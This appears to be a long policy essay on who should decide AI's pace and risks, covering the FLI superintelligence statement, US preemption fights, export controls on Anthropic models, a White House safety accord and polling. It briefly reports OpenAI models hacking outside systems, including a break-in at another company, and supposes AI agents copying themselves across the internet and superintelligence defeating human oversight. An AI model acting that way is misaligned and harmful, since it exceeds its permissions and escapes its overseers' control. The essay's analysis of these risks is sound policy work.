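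In July 2023 the philosopher Seth Lazar and Alondra Nelson, a former acting director of the White House science office, published an editorial in *Science* titled "AI safety on whose terms?". Lazar's *Advocating for Sociotechnical AI Safety with Alondra Nelson in Science* summarises it as an argument against a narrowly technical approach. A "sociotechnical" approach studies the risks of an AI system together with the institutions and people around it. Data & Society's *Sociotechnical Approach to AI Policy* (2026) urges policymakers to adopt this approach.

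The definition of "safety" affects what a law covers. Wang (2024) explains in *Contesting AI Safety* that the White House's 2022 Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights included discrimination and bias under safety. California's SB 1047 was aimed at mass casualties and comparable harm. A hiring program that rejects everyone over 50 is therefore unsafe under the Blueprint but outside the scope of SB 1047. Whoever writes the definition decides whose injuries count, usually before the public debate begins. *What Is AI Safety?* (2025) concludes that people should judge every effort to prevent harm from AI on its merits, without sorting the harms into central and marginal ones.

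An inspector who has to certify that a model is "safe" needs to know which tests to run. When the definition is this broad, covering privacy, jobs, bias and bioweapons, a failure in one area can be overlooked if the model passes in the others. Separate laws for separate harms may protect people better than a single law on "safety".

A defender of technical work has a stronger reply. If a whole town spends a year agreeing on what its hospital's AI should do, but the engineers can't make the AI follow the agreement, the year was wasted, because an AI that nobody can control isn't safe on anyone's terms. Once control is possible, though, someone will have it, so Lazar and Nelson's question about whose terms apply still needs an answer.

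### Two conditions for building superintelligence

The Future of Life Institute's Statement on Superintelligence clearly separates the question of who may decide from the question of how dangerous AI is. The prohibition it proposes would end only with both broad scientific consensus on safety, which concerns technical risk, and "strong public buy-in", which concerns legitimacy. If every scientist agreed that superintelligence was safe and the public still refused it, the prohibition would remain. According to Rost, more than 133,000 people had signed the statement by spring 2026.

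*Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026) quotes Anthony Aguirre, the institute's director, on the lack of consent: "Nobody developing these AI systems has been asking humanity if this is OK." The introduction to the Statement, which Mowshowitz reprints in *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*, mentions lost jobs, freedom and dignity before extinction. Someone who expects superintelligence to be harmless could therefore sign the Statement because developers had not asked for humanity's consent.

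The signatories don't agree about what they signed. The computer scientist Stuart Russell told the institute that it was "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", only a demand for adequate safety measures. Another signatory, writing in Asia Times, described it as an unequivocal call for a global ban. Russell's reading fits the condition about safety but fits the one about the public much less well, because no safety measure could satisfy a public that doesn't want the technology.

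The Statement's main weakness is that it requires public buy-in for building superintelligence but not for prohibiting it. A prohibition also binds people, including patients who hope for cures, and needs their authority as much as building does. The wording also lets a minority keep the ban in place. If a third of the relevant scientists never agreed, there would be no broad consensus, no matter how many voters wanted to go ahead. Holding a vote on the prohibition itself every few years would answer both objections.

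It is also unclear whose buy-in counts. *The perpetual technological cage* explains that its writer signed because, without a global consensus, everyone would share the risks but only some would share the benefits. This describes the problem fairly, but a global consensus would need agreement from the publics of nearly 200 countries, and many of their governments don't allow free debate. A survey in one country is much easier to conduct but leaves out most of the people at risk.

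### Where danger and authority meet

Although the questions are separate, how dangerous AI seems can affect who gets to decide. Great danger is the usual justification for emergency powers, which let a government temporarily set aside ordinary laws and oversight. Cremer and Kemp call the habit of using these powers the "Stomp Reflex" and think fear of extinction is the perfect excuse for it. The United States adopted the Patriot Act 45 days after the attacks of September 2001, and the act became part of the basis for a surveillance network that lasted long after the emergency. Nuclear weapons led to the president alone having the power to launch an attack that could kill tens of millions.

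Cremer and Kemp also cite a study of natural disasters in which more people died where governments used more emergency provisions, even after allowing for the size of the disaster. That evidence is suggestive at best, since a government may use emergency powers because its response is already going badly. Some dangers also need an immediate response. If AI agents were copying themselves across the internet, a legislature that met the following week would be too late.

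Danger can justify a faster procedure, but it doesn't determine who may use it. A legislature can settle much of this before an emergency by deciding who may act, on what evidence and for how long, and by giving a court the final say afterwards. The FRONTIER Act, for example, limits suspension orders to 90 days.

Private violence is a starker example of the same point. On a crude utilitarian calculation, a man who is certain that a laboratory will kill everyone has a reason to attack it. But nobody has authorized him, and nobody can appeal against what he does. After an attack whose suspected perpetrator had reportedly posted on its public forum, PauseAI condemned all violence as "antithetical to everything we stand for", according to Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies*. Its members can believe that the risk is enormous and still deny that this belief entitles anyone to use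 violence.

Consent to risk ties the question of who may decide more closely to how dangerous AI is. A patient may agree to an operation with a 10% chance of death, but a surgeon may not perform it without consent just because the odds look good. People who never agreed to a risk from AI have grounds to object that imposing it was illegitimate, even if the disaster never happens, and their objection is stronger when the risk is greater.

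Consent can't mean that everyone has a veto, however. American drivers kill about one person for every 80 million miles they drive, and nobody asks each pedestrian for permission. People put up with this because nearly everyone benefits from roads, elected governments set the rules, and insurers pay the victims. AI companies could meet the first two conditions with effort, but they couldn't compensate the victims of extinction because nobody would be left to pay.

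Accelerationists can make the same complaint about regulation, since a person who dies while a government holds up a cure didn't consent to that either. Both sides are right that their opponents would impose risks on people without asking. But survivors can challenge and repeal a bad ban, though too late for some patients, while extinction would leave no one to challenge the decision that led to it.

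Declining to regulate is also a decision, because existing law then leaves the choice to whoever owns the computers. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser, told the interviewer Wiblin that democratic government is "sort of meant to be reactive", with officials responding to what the public wants. He holds this view even though he thinks superintelligence in some form will very probably arrive within 20 years. His view has some merit, because officials who act ahead of public opinion have weaker authority. But a legislature that debates a licensing bill and votes it down has given its reasons and can answer for the result, whereas if it never holds the debate, the companies decide and no one takes responsibility.

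Estimates of technical risk depend partly on who is in charge. A reader's comment under Narayanan and Kapoor's essay explains why. Astronomers can estimate the chance of an asteroid impact by assuming that nobody tries to stop it. AI has no such baseline, because it exists only if people build it, and companies make it more controllable as they make it useful. A forecaster therefore has to specify the conditions, such as five companies under close inspection or 50 under none. The risk under each set of conditions is still a matter of fact, but a single figure for "the risk from AI" usually includes an unstated guess about politics.

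Measures that make AI less dangerous can also make control over it less legitimate. If only a few companies may build frontier models, inspectors have fewer companies to watch. But pgasawa, in *Unsafe AI or Consolidated Power*, reports the worry that a few unelected people would then decide who may use the technology and on what terms.

Very capable AI could also undermine the tests themselves. Ordinarily, if one test fails, the others can still work, so voters can remove a minister who gives bad reasons. Rost considers a superintelligence with a limited role in government and finds that the tests begin to fail together, because each needs people who can understand what the system is doing. Citizens who can't follow its reasoning can't judge its reasons, know when to punish it or tell which decisions to contest. Rost thinks better institutions could solve some of these problems, but that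 the problems of judging reasons and contesting decisions need new political theory. The case is hypothetical, but a regulator that relies on one AI to judge whether another is safe would already face a mild version of it.

### Is talk of process a way to stall?

People on both sides have reason to suspect that calls for the public to decide favor their opponents. To someone who expects superintelligence in 2027, a call for years of public deliberation sounds like permission for the companies to finish building it. To an accelerationist, a demand for "strong public buy-in" sounds like a ban proposed by people who don't want to call it one.

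Motives are hard to check and don't affect whether an argument is sound, but it is easier to check what a person asks for. Someone who sincerely cares about process should apply the same tests to the outcome they favour, name a procedure that would satisfy them, and accept its result if they lose.

On these criteria the Statement on Superintelligence does poorly, because it sets no test for the prohibition and names no procedure for measuring buy-in. Narayanan and Kapoor ask much more of those who would restrict AI than of those who build it, but they want governments to adopt some policies immediately, so they aren't stalling. Cremer and Kemp do best, because they name procedures that could go against them as easily as against anyone else. An assembly could vote for more technology, or for harsher emergency powers, than they would like.

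The charge is strongest when it is about time. Edelman and colleagues note that democratic feedback and regulation work over years or decades, while technology changes much faster. The charge would have force against a ten-year constitutional convention, but not every procedure is that slow. The British climate assembly of 2020 brought together 108 citizens, chosen to reflect the population, for six weekends between January and May. Those four months are about a month longer than the longest waiting period that Amodei proposes between models.

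Anyone who asks for deliberation has to say what may happen in the meantime. If companies can keep training stronger models while an assembly meets, they may settle the question before it votes. If all training stops, the people who wanted a halt get one without having won the argument. A legislature could instead allow training up to the level of existing models and forbid anything stronger until a fixed date, when the restriction would lapse unless the legislature voted to renew it. Neither side would then gain much by prolonging the discussion.

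## Who decides now, and by what procedure?

No American official has the general job of deciding how fast AI develops or which models companies may release. Since 2025 the president, Congress, the states and the companies have each claimed part of that job. The table applies the four tests of a legitimate decision to what they did or proposed.

| Decision | Authority | Accountability | Public reasons | Challenge |
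|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Ban on state AI laws in a 2025 budget bill** | Elected legislators | Recorded votes | Little debate in the House, more in the Senate | Repeal |
| **December 2025 order against state laws** | The president, without a new statute | Elections, Congress | Published | States can sue |
| **Withdrawal of two Anthropic models, June 2026** | An export-control statute of doubtful reach | Questions from Congress | Private letter, unpublished evidence | Negotiation, or slow court cases |
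| **White House Accord, September 2026** | None from the public | Company boards | Published, but brief | None |
| **Pacing agreement among companies (proposed)** | None from the public | Outside verifiers, if companies admit them | Essays and statements | Antitrust suits |

### Can Washington override the states?

Preemption is when a federal law or policy overrides or forbids state laws on the same subject. In May 2025 the House of Representatives voted 215 to 214 for a budget bill that would have banned states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years. A budget bill can pass the Senate by a simple majority, while most other bills need 60 of 100 votes, so the ban had a better chance there than it would have had as a separate bill. But few House members paid much attention to the ban. Marjorie Taylor Greene, a Republican who voted for the bill, said afterwards that she had not known the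 ban was in it.

Supporters in the Senate turned the ban into a condition on federal broadband money, then tried to shorten it to five years. On 1 July 2025, senators voted 99 to 1 to strike it from the bill. The margin exaggerates the opposition, because Ted Cruz, who had led the effort to pass the ban, also voted to strike it once the compromise collapsed. The ban would not have replaced the state laws with federal rules, so a senator could reject it and still want a single national standard. Still, each senator's vote is on the public record.

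President Trump returned to the subject with an executive order on 11 December 2025. It directs the Attorney General to sue states over their AI laws and revives funding conditions similar to those that Congress had not enacted, according to the law firm Orrick's *5 Things to Know About Trump's AI Executive Order* (2025). The Commerce Department had until 11 March 2026 to publish a list of "onerous" state laws, according to Jenner & Block's *Trump Administration Issues Executive Order in Attempt to Preempt State AI Laws*. Many members of Congress, including Republicans, had opposed an earlier draft. Morrison Foerster (2025) notes that the final version limited the federal law it called for, for example by letting states keep their power to protect children.

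An executive order can't cancel a state law. Only Congress, or an agency using powers that Congress gave it, can do that. Until then, the Attorney General has to persuade a judge that a state law violates the Constitution or conflicts with an existing federal statute. One possible argument is that California's rules burden companies in other states. But in 2023 the Supreme Court let stand a California law against selling pork from tightly confined pigs, although nearly all the pork Californians eat comes from other places. The order's practical force therefore comes mostly from the threat to sue states or withhold money from them.

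Defenders of preemption can question the states' authority as well as the cost of their rules. DWT (2025), another law firm, lists a "patchwork" of state rules among the main concerns behind the order. A company trains one model and sells it everywhere, so California's legislators in effect write rules for Texans, who can't vote them out. This is a good reason for Congress to pass a federal law, but a poor one for the president to act alone five months after the Senate, where Texans are represented, rejected a ban on state rules. The funding conditions are especially hard to defend, because the Constitution gives Congress control of federal spending. Unless the law behind a grant lets officials add conditions, they are imposing a penalty that Congress declined to impose.

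In March 2026 the White House published a National Policy Framework for AI, which made recommendations to Congress. Asking Congress to act satisfies the test of authority much better than acting without it. But by early December, Congress had not passed a law overriding the states' AI rules.

### How did the government take control of releases?

Trump had planned to sign a broader order on frontier models on 21 May 2026. He postponed it because he disliked "certain aspects", reportedly after calls from David Sacks and other technology leaders (Mitchell 2026, *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats*). According to press accounts cited in Just Security's *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State*, officials cut the planned review period from 90 days to 30 to satisfy the industry.

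He signed the shorter version, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, on 2 June. Under it, the director of the National Security Agency decides which models count as "covered frontier models", using classified tests of their hacking ability. A developer can then let the government examine such a model for up to 30 days before giving it to "trusted partners", whom the government helps to choose. The order rules out a mandatory licence. It also gives companies no rights they could enforce in court. That clause is standard in executive orders, but the law firm Wilson Sonsini points out that a developer can do little to challenge a designation when the record is classified and the standard is undefined.

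Just Security also points out that the order does not define a trusted partner or limit how long a model may stay with such partners after the 30 days before the public gets it. On this reading, the government and the leading companies could keep a powerful model to themselves indefinitely, under rules they wrote together, though officials may never use the order that way.

On 9 June Anthropic released Fable 5, a public version of its Mythos model with safeguards against hacking. A person close to the company told Reuters that the government had tested the model beforehand and approved its release (*US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*, Dawn, 2026). Amazon researchers then told officials they had found a way around the safeguards. On 12 June Howard Lutnick, the Commerce Secretary, wrote to Amodei that Anthropic would need a licence to give any foreign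 national access to Fable 5 or Mythos 5, including those who lived in the United States or worked for the company. He cited the danger that military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia would use the models, and threatened criminal and civil penalties.

Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the government's letter arrived at 5:21 on a Friday afternoon and gave no details of the security concern. Anthropic disabled Fable 5 and a second model for everyone that day. It said the technique had found only a few minor, already known flaws, which other public models could also find.

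The two sides disagree about what came before the letter. Sacks said Amodei refused when officials asked him to fix the problem or withdraw the model (Fortune, 2026). A senior White House official called the controls "a last resort" in a remark to Politico quoted by the IAPP, a privacy association. But a source close to Anthropic told FOX Business that officials had demanded the model's removal within 90 minutes without giving details, and that the company never refused to fix anything (both accounts appear in *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*). About 80 cybersecurity executives and experts asked the government to lift the controls. Their objection is some evidence that officials overestimated the flaw, though the government may have known things these experts did not.

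The government's defenders have a reasonable case for acting quickly. If the flaw had been as serious as officials believed, foreign agents could have used it before Congress held a hearing. Publishing the details might also have shown attackers how to exploit it. But neither point explains why the government could not have published its reasons once Anthropic had repaired the model.

Whether Lutnick had the authority is less clear. He relied on a law Congress passed, the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. The Commerce Department regularly uses private letters under that law to restrict sales of chips to China, but no earlier letter was nearly as broad, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*. Export-control experts told Reuters that the export regulations do not cover access over the internet, which is how users normally reach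 an AI model. Anthropic complied and negotiated instead of suing, so no judge has decided whether the order was lawful.

The government let selected partners use Mythos 5 again on 26 June and lifted the remaining controls on 30 June. Fable 5 was back by 1 July, as Bove (2026) reported in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*.

*Lawmakers demand answers on the administration's Anthropic restrictions* (Duncan, 2026) reported that two Democrats and two Republicans in Congress wrote to Lutnick on 18 June, asking what analysis officials had done and whether other companies should expect the same treatment. At a hearing in July, Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, said that no other departments had reviewed the decision and that the law did not require them to. He said the decision rested on the government's own assessment of the risk,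 which the government has not published.

### Is this a licensing system?

OpenAI released its next model, GPT-5.6, on 26 June, but only to a small group of partners, because the government had asked it to. OpenAI had just seen another company face consequences for disappointing the government. On 8 July Axios reported that the administration had approved a broad launch. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, by Adam Conner of the Center for American Progress, argues from this sequence that the review is voluntary in name only. Conner thinks the steps together amount to licensing, though no single step does.

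Kessler's testimony is better evidence than the sequence of events that the arrangement is not purely voluntary, because he mentioned a penalty for refusing. When a congressman asked how the government could make the next company cooperate, he answered that companies now know his bureau has "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they don't follow the order's procedure (S&P Global, 2026).

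This description has support on the right as well as from the Democratic-leaning Center for American Progress. *What Should Be Done* (2026), from the Foundation for American Innovation, calls the arrangement an involuntary preapproval regime. CSIS's earlier *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order* reached nearly the opposite conclusion, describing the June order as proof that the administration had little appetite for regulation. That is a fair reading of the order's text, but the text matters less now that officials have shown how they will act against a company that displeases them.

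"Licensing" is too generous a word, because AI companies have some of the burdens of a licence without the protections. A pilot, for example, can read the requirements, take the test and appeal if she fails. The administration finished its review framework around 1 August but has not published it. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, written for the legal site Lawfare in October, notes that outsiders still don't know which models the framework covers, who has seen it, or whether companies may share models with foreign governments. He imagines officials naming the Republican National Committee a trusted partner before an election and leaving out the Democratic National Committee. Nobody has shown that this has happened, but it would be hard to find out while the framework is secret.

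Protect Democracy, a nonprofit group, sued on 1 September to obtain the framework and its legal basis (Allen's *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (2026)). The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports that the two sides reached an agreement in September. On 30 October the government replied that it would withhold all 30 records it had found, a total of 60 pages (Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026)). The framework takes up seven of those pages. A government can have good reasons to classify its tests, since a hostile developer could train a model to pass them, but it is harder to see why a company's right of appeal, if it has one, should be secret.

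On 3 August, five Democratic U.S. senators asked for the legal basis for restricting models, the criteria, and the procedure by which a company could submit evidence and seek reconsideration (*Senate AI Model Access Letter*, 2026). They wrote that the government "cannot be passive" after OpenAI's models broke into another company, and they did not defend unrestricted release. Their complaint was that unpredictable decisions would drive customers to Chinese models.

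Courts can correct the executive, though slowly. The Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk early in 2026, after the company refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. In August a federal judge found the government's actions "illegal and baseless", according to FedScoop's *Trump administration attempts to punish, ban Anthropic were unlawful, judge rules* (2026). The case did not concern the export controls, but it shows that a company can win. However, it took about half a year, and a model kept off the market for that long may be obsolete by the time it returns.

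### Can a promise be "morally binding"?

On 29 September 2026 the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. They were Amodei of Anthropic, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Sundar Pichai of Google, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Elon Musk of xAI and Jensen Huang of Nvidia. The document has one page of commitments and one page of signatures. Trump called it "morally binding" and compared it to a constitution, as Basu (2026) reported in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*.

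Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, sets out its four layers of control:

- **Internal controls** monitor what a model can do and whether it is aligned, during training and in use. They should also keep models from breaking into other systems.
- **An internal team** checks that these controls work and that someone fixes any problems.
- **An independent outside auditor** makes its own assessment of the controls.
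- **An independent committee of the board** receives reports from the other three and makes sure the company acts on them.

All the reports go to the company's own directors. The Accord doesn't require anyone to inform the government or the public, and it doesn't penalize a company that ignores its auditor. Shareholders elect the directors, and at Meta, Zuckerberg controls a majority of the votes, so he could replace the members of a committee supervising him, however conscientious they were.

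The companies' recent record is another reason to want more than internal reports. On the day of the signing, the New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began to hack outside systems. *Prominent tech CEOs sign voluntary White House AI safety accord* (Deutscher, 2026) reports that the signatories had already adopted several of the measures, so the Accord may have changed less than the ceremony suggested.

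Sacks presented the Accord as a success in which the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety. This view has some merit. Six rivals agreed on a common list of precautions in a month when Congress did not agree on any, and a company's engineers usually know its systems better than officials do. The list also goes further than some laws. California's SB 53, for example, doesn't require an outside auditor or a board committee. If a company copied the commitments into the safety framework that SB 53 requires it to publish, it could be fined for breaking them.

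Amodei called the Accord "a start". The signatories acknowledged that laws or regulations might eventually make the measures compulsory. Until then, someone harmed by one of these models can't use the Accord to demand anything.

### May competitors agree to slow down?

The Accord leaves each company to choose its own speed. On 3 September, five state legislators had asked for a more ambitious arrangement. *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (Bores, Gounardes and colleagues, 2026) urged the frontier companies to negotiate a "Mutually Agreed Pacing Framework" at once and let third parties verify it. The signatories were lead sponsors of the frontier AI laws in New York, Illinois and California, which they describe as enacted. They said that company action could not replace government action, but that AI was probably advancing faster than governments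 could respond.

Although it is odd for legislators to ask companies to do what legislators could require, a single state can't easily set the pace of a national industry. The five legislators never claimed to be acting for their legislatures, and their request, published on the New York Assembly's website, has no more legal force than an open letter.

Amodei's essay calling for a slowdown appeared about ten days later, and the leaders of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceX backed it. On 18 September, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that this public support amounted to an illegal agreement among competitors (Associated Press, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*, September 2026).

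American antitrust law forbids competitors from agreeing to limit what they sell, because customers then pay more for less. An agreement to delay better models looks a lot like that, but the subscribers who are suing still have to prove that one exists. Several executives praising the same essay is weak evidence, since courts do not infer a conspiracy from similar behaviour alone. If the companies signed a pacing framework, an agreement would be much easier to prove.

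Good intentions might not protect such a framework from antitrust law. In 1978 the Supreme Court heard a case against an engineers' association that had forbidden its members to compete on price. The association argued that cheap engineering would lead to dangerous buildings. The Court refused to consider whether that was true, because Congress had already chosen competition and the engineers could not agree among themselves to override that choice. AI companies could argue that an AI catastrophe would be worse than a collapsed bridge, but this is much the same safety argument that the engineers made.

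Amodei therefore asked the US government for a narrow antitrust waiver that would cover talks about safety. Altman replied that safety work need not wait for one. Both may be right, because companies can already exchange research on how to isolate a model during testing, while a joint limit on capabilities is much riskier for them. A promise by federal officials not to prosecute would help only a little, because it would not stop private plaintiffs such as the subscribers. Only Congress could protect companies from all antitrust claims. Most of the antitrust experts who answered a question from the US Chamber of Commerce for *AI & Antitrust* (November 2026) opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators.

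Supporters of a pact can reply that the public never voted for the race either, but competition at least lets customers leave a company that treats them badly. They could not escape a pact that included every leading developer. Such a pact could also preserve the current leaders' advantage while presenting it as a safety measure.

The law does let competitors jointly ask a legislature for rules, even rules that would limit competition, because legislators then make the decision. Congress could lawfully enact a limit on the speed of AI development at the request of six companies, even though the same limit could be illegal if the companies agreed on it in private.

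### Should a company leader set the pace?

Karpf thinks Amodei is the wrong person to propose the speed limit, whatever its merits. He accepts that Amodei believes what he writes, but objects that every proposal in the September essay would benefit Anthropic, and that the company could revise any of them once it got in the way. He would rather see the Federal Trade Commission enforce existing law more aggressively, as Lina Khan has suggested.

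Karpf's best example is the pay of embedded evaluators. He says he keeps seeing Anthropic advertise entry-level jobs at around $400,000 a year. If evaluators earn as much, he argues, the money will probably come from people who are heavily invested in the company. If they earn a fifth of that for similar work at the next desk, they will eventually apply for a job at Anthropic. He compares the arrangement to Arthur Andersen's relationship with Enron, whose books the accounting firm approved before Enron collapsed in 2001. He also cites a critic who argues that METR has too few staff and that Anthropic can withdraw whatever power METR has over it.

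Karpf overstates his case when he writes that Amodei wants the industry to regulate itself. Three months earlier, Anthropic had proposed giving governments the power to block dangerous models, and in November Amodei asked for a power to stop training as well. A law would not solve the salary problem, either. Bank supervisors also earn less than bankers, and some of them leave to work for banks. But a bank can't throw its supervisor out, which is an important advantage of supervision by law.

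Amodei could fairly answer that company leaders already set the pace, and that a leader who said nothing would be setting a fast pace. Anyone may propose a rule, including someone who would profit from it, but it becomes a problem when the same person decides where the limit falls. A judge who owns shares in a company steps aside from its case, however honest she is, and Amodei's stake in Anthropic gives the public a similar reason to want someone else to decide.

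### Who is going around the legislature?

Both camps have faced this accusation. Critics of the Trump administration cite the December order's funding conditions and the June letter to Anthropic. At the July hearing, Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the House Foreign Affairs Committee, complained that officials were making major policy through private letters to individual companies. The R Street Institute's *Trump promised to bring order to AI oversight. That lasted 2 weeks* (2026) quotes Adam Thierer, a libertarian fellow at the institute, who thought the administration's priority had become taking down Anthropic. Thierer usually opposes AI regulation, so he had no partisan reason to criticize the administration.

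Accelerationists made the same charge against President Biden. In October 2023 he issued an executive order that used the Defense Production Act, a Korean War-era law, to make developers report on their largest training runs. Many people who feared extinction welcomed the order, though it also covered many other issues. House Republicans held a hearing titled "White House Overreach on AI" in March 2024, and Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office.

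People who want restraint have since turned to the companies and the courts. The proposed pacing framework would not need a vote by any legislature. In November 2026, four nonprofits sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and Musk's AI company, asking a court to freeze frontier development because of the danger of cyberattacks and catastrophe (Nagle 2026, *Nonprofits Sue Five Frontier AI Companies to Freeze Development*). A lawsuit bypasses legislators less than an executive order does, because a judge has to apply existing law, hear both sides and explain the result. But if the nonprofits won everything they asked for, the United States would have a pause that no legislator had voted for.

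The evidence against the administration is currently stronger because it consists of officials' actions, while the pacing framework and the freeze are only requests. That may be more because the administration holds office than because its opponents have greater respect for legislatures. Accelerationists want one federal standard to replace the state laws, and Amodei wants a lawful power to block a model. Only Congress can properly grant either, and the FRONTIER Act contains a version of both.

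## What does the public want?

Most Americans want more regulation of AI and think companies are developing it too fast, according to both progressive and conservative pollsters. It is much less clear whether people would let the government block models, let alone ban training them, because pollsters rarely describe a particular law and its drawbacks.

### How many people want more regulation?

The AP-NORC Center polled 2,140 American adults on 24–28 September 2026. Of these, 64% said AI was developing too fast and 8% said too slowly (Labow, 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*). About eight in ten called it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*). Slightly under half said the same of competing with China. The interviews took place within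 a month of Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic and Amodei's call for a slowdown, so some of the worry may fade.

"Human control" can mean stopping a superintelligence from taking over or having a doctor check a diagnosis. *Americans Are Open to AI in Healthcare* (Yam, Kikuchi and Pasquini, 2026), a Pew Research Center survey of 3,488 adults conducted in June, found that most did not want medical AI working without human oversight. So the eight in ten probably include many people who have never thought about extinction.

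In October, 66% of Americans wanted more regulation of AI and 12% wanted less, according to Navigator Research's *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Support for more regulation had risen six points since December 2025. Navigator is a progressive polling project, but Rasmussen Reports, which conservatives often cite, found in September that nearly two-thirds of voters supported government regulation (*Artificial Intelligence Issue Favors Democrats*). *Most Say Trump, Congress Don’t Take AI Risks Seriously* (Political Wire, 2026) cites a Reuters/Ipsos poll in which most voters wanted new rules.

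In a 2025 survey by Gallup and the Special Competitive Studies Project, 80% of adults wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if AI developed more slowly as a result, while 9% preferred faster development with fewer rules. But "more slowly" is vague, and people might answer differently if the question mentioned a specific consequence, such as a delayed cancer drug.

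### Where do the 26 and 46 percent come from?

In *The Coming AI Backlash*, published by the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, McGuire calls AI "deeply unpopular" and writes that 26% of voters feel positive about it and 46% feel negative. NBC News (2026) polled 1,000 registered voters between 27 February and 3 March to get these figures, which have a margin of error of about three points. Voters rated their feelings about a list of people and things, including Donald Trump, the Pope, Iran and AI. McGuire leaves out the 27% who said they felt neutral about AI.

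Later in the same interview, NBC asked whether the benefits of AI outweigh its risks or the reverse. In response, 57% said the risks outweigh the benefits and 34% said the benefits outweigh the risks. On the earlier question, 46% had felt negative about AI and 26% positive. The same people answered both questions on the same day, so news events can't explain the change. The second question offered no neutral option and asked for a judgement instead of a feeling. At least 11% of voters did not feel negative about AI but still thought its risks outweighed its benefits.

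McGuire also writes that only 10% of Americans are more excited than concerned about AI. That matches Pew's figure for 2025, but 38% that year said they were equally excited and concerned. The table compares the two NBC questions with a Pew question from June 2026, reported in *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (Park, 2026), and a question from early 2026 in the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *AI Topline*, a survey of 1,330 people.

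| Survey and question | Positive | Neutral or mixed | Negative |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Annenberg Public Policy Center:** effect on the US over 10 years | 17% | 32% | 42% |
| **NBC News:** feelings about AI | 26% | 27% | 46% |
| **Pew:** more excited or more concerned | 9% | 37% | 52% |
| **NBC News:** benefits or risks greater | 34% | 2% (not offered) | 57% |

The share of Americans who give a negative answer about AI ranges from 42% to 57% depending on the question's wording, so people can accurately cite different levels of dislike. But negative answers outnumber positive ones in every row of the table, whatever the wording.

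Repeating the same question is a better way to measure change. In Pew's surveys, the share of adults who were more concerned than excited rose from 37% in 2021 to 52% in 2023, and it was still 52% in June 2026, before OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in. Pew surveyed another 5,273 adults on 12–18 October, and *Americans' Views of AI Turned More Negative in 2026* (Park, 2026) reports that a larger share were worried about AI moving too fast. The share who expected AI to harm the environment and schools had also risen sharply, though these two concerns have little to do with losing control of a superintelligence.

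### Does support for regulation mean support for a ban?

The largest survey suggests that many people want regulation without wanting a ban. YouGov surveyed 51,993 Americans aged 16 and over for Anthropic (2026) in November and December 2025, and 71% said the government should be involved in developing and regulating AI. But when asked about eight specific areas, a majority wanted more than a minimal government role in only two, privacy (56%) and child safety (52%).

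Respondents to Anthropic's survey also chose the three actions they thought would do most to ensure that AI serves humanity. Holding companies liable for harm came first with 47%, and putting safety before growth got 44%. Only 27% chose slowing AI development for safety, less than half the share who told AP-NORC that AI was developing too fast. People can say AI is developing too fast without supporting any particular remedy, while in Anthropic's survey slowing down was one of several remedies, of which they could pick only three. The wording may not explain the whole difference, because the polls were also nine months apart and the news in between was alarming.

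The Future of Life Institute polled 2,000 American adults in the autumn of 2025, shortly before it published the Statement on Superintelligence. In the poll, 64% thought nobody should develop superhuman AI until it is proven safe and controllable, or that nobody should ever develop it. Only 5% wanted it as quickly as possible. This is good evidence that the public opposes racing ahead, but it doesn't show majority support for a permanent ban, because the 64% includes people who would accept superhuman AI once it is proven safe.

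Both sponsors have an interest in the results. The Future of Life Institute campaigns for a prohibition, and Anthropic used its announcement to promote its own policy proposals. A sponsor chooses the questions and decides which results to put in the headline, even if an independent firm does the interviews. Anthropic's finding that only 15% of Americans trust AI companies to decide how AI is developed and used is easier to believe because it embarrasses the company.

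The federal government did little better, at 20%, while 43% trusted independent experts. Navigator also found that people most trusted experts outside government and industry to regulate AI. Many Americans therefore want the government to act but don't trust it to make the decisions. These findings are more encouraging for proposals that rely on outside auditors, such as the FRONTIER Act, than for ones that let an official decide alone.

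Some pollsters do ask about particular measures. *Survey shows bipartisan support for federal AI safety regulations* (Baeza Garcia, 2026) describes a July survey that found strong support in both parties for a federal AI agency and for government-designed tests. But people who support an agency may not want it to have the power to stop a model.

### Are Democrats and Republicans moving apart?

Majorities in both parties want regulation, but the Democratic majority is larger.

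| Poll and answer | Democrats | Independents | Republicans | Gap between parties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Anthropic, late 2025:** government should be involved | 79% | 69% | 68% | 11 points |
| **Navigator Research, October 2026:** more regulation | 74% | 56% | 61% | 13 points |
| **Labow, September 2026:** AI developing too fast | 76% | not given | 54% | 22 points |

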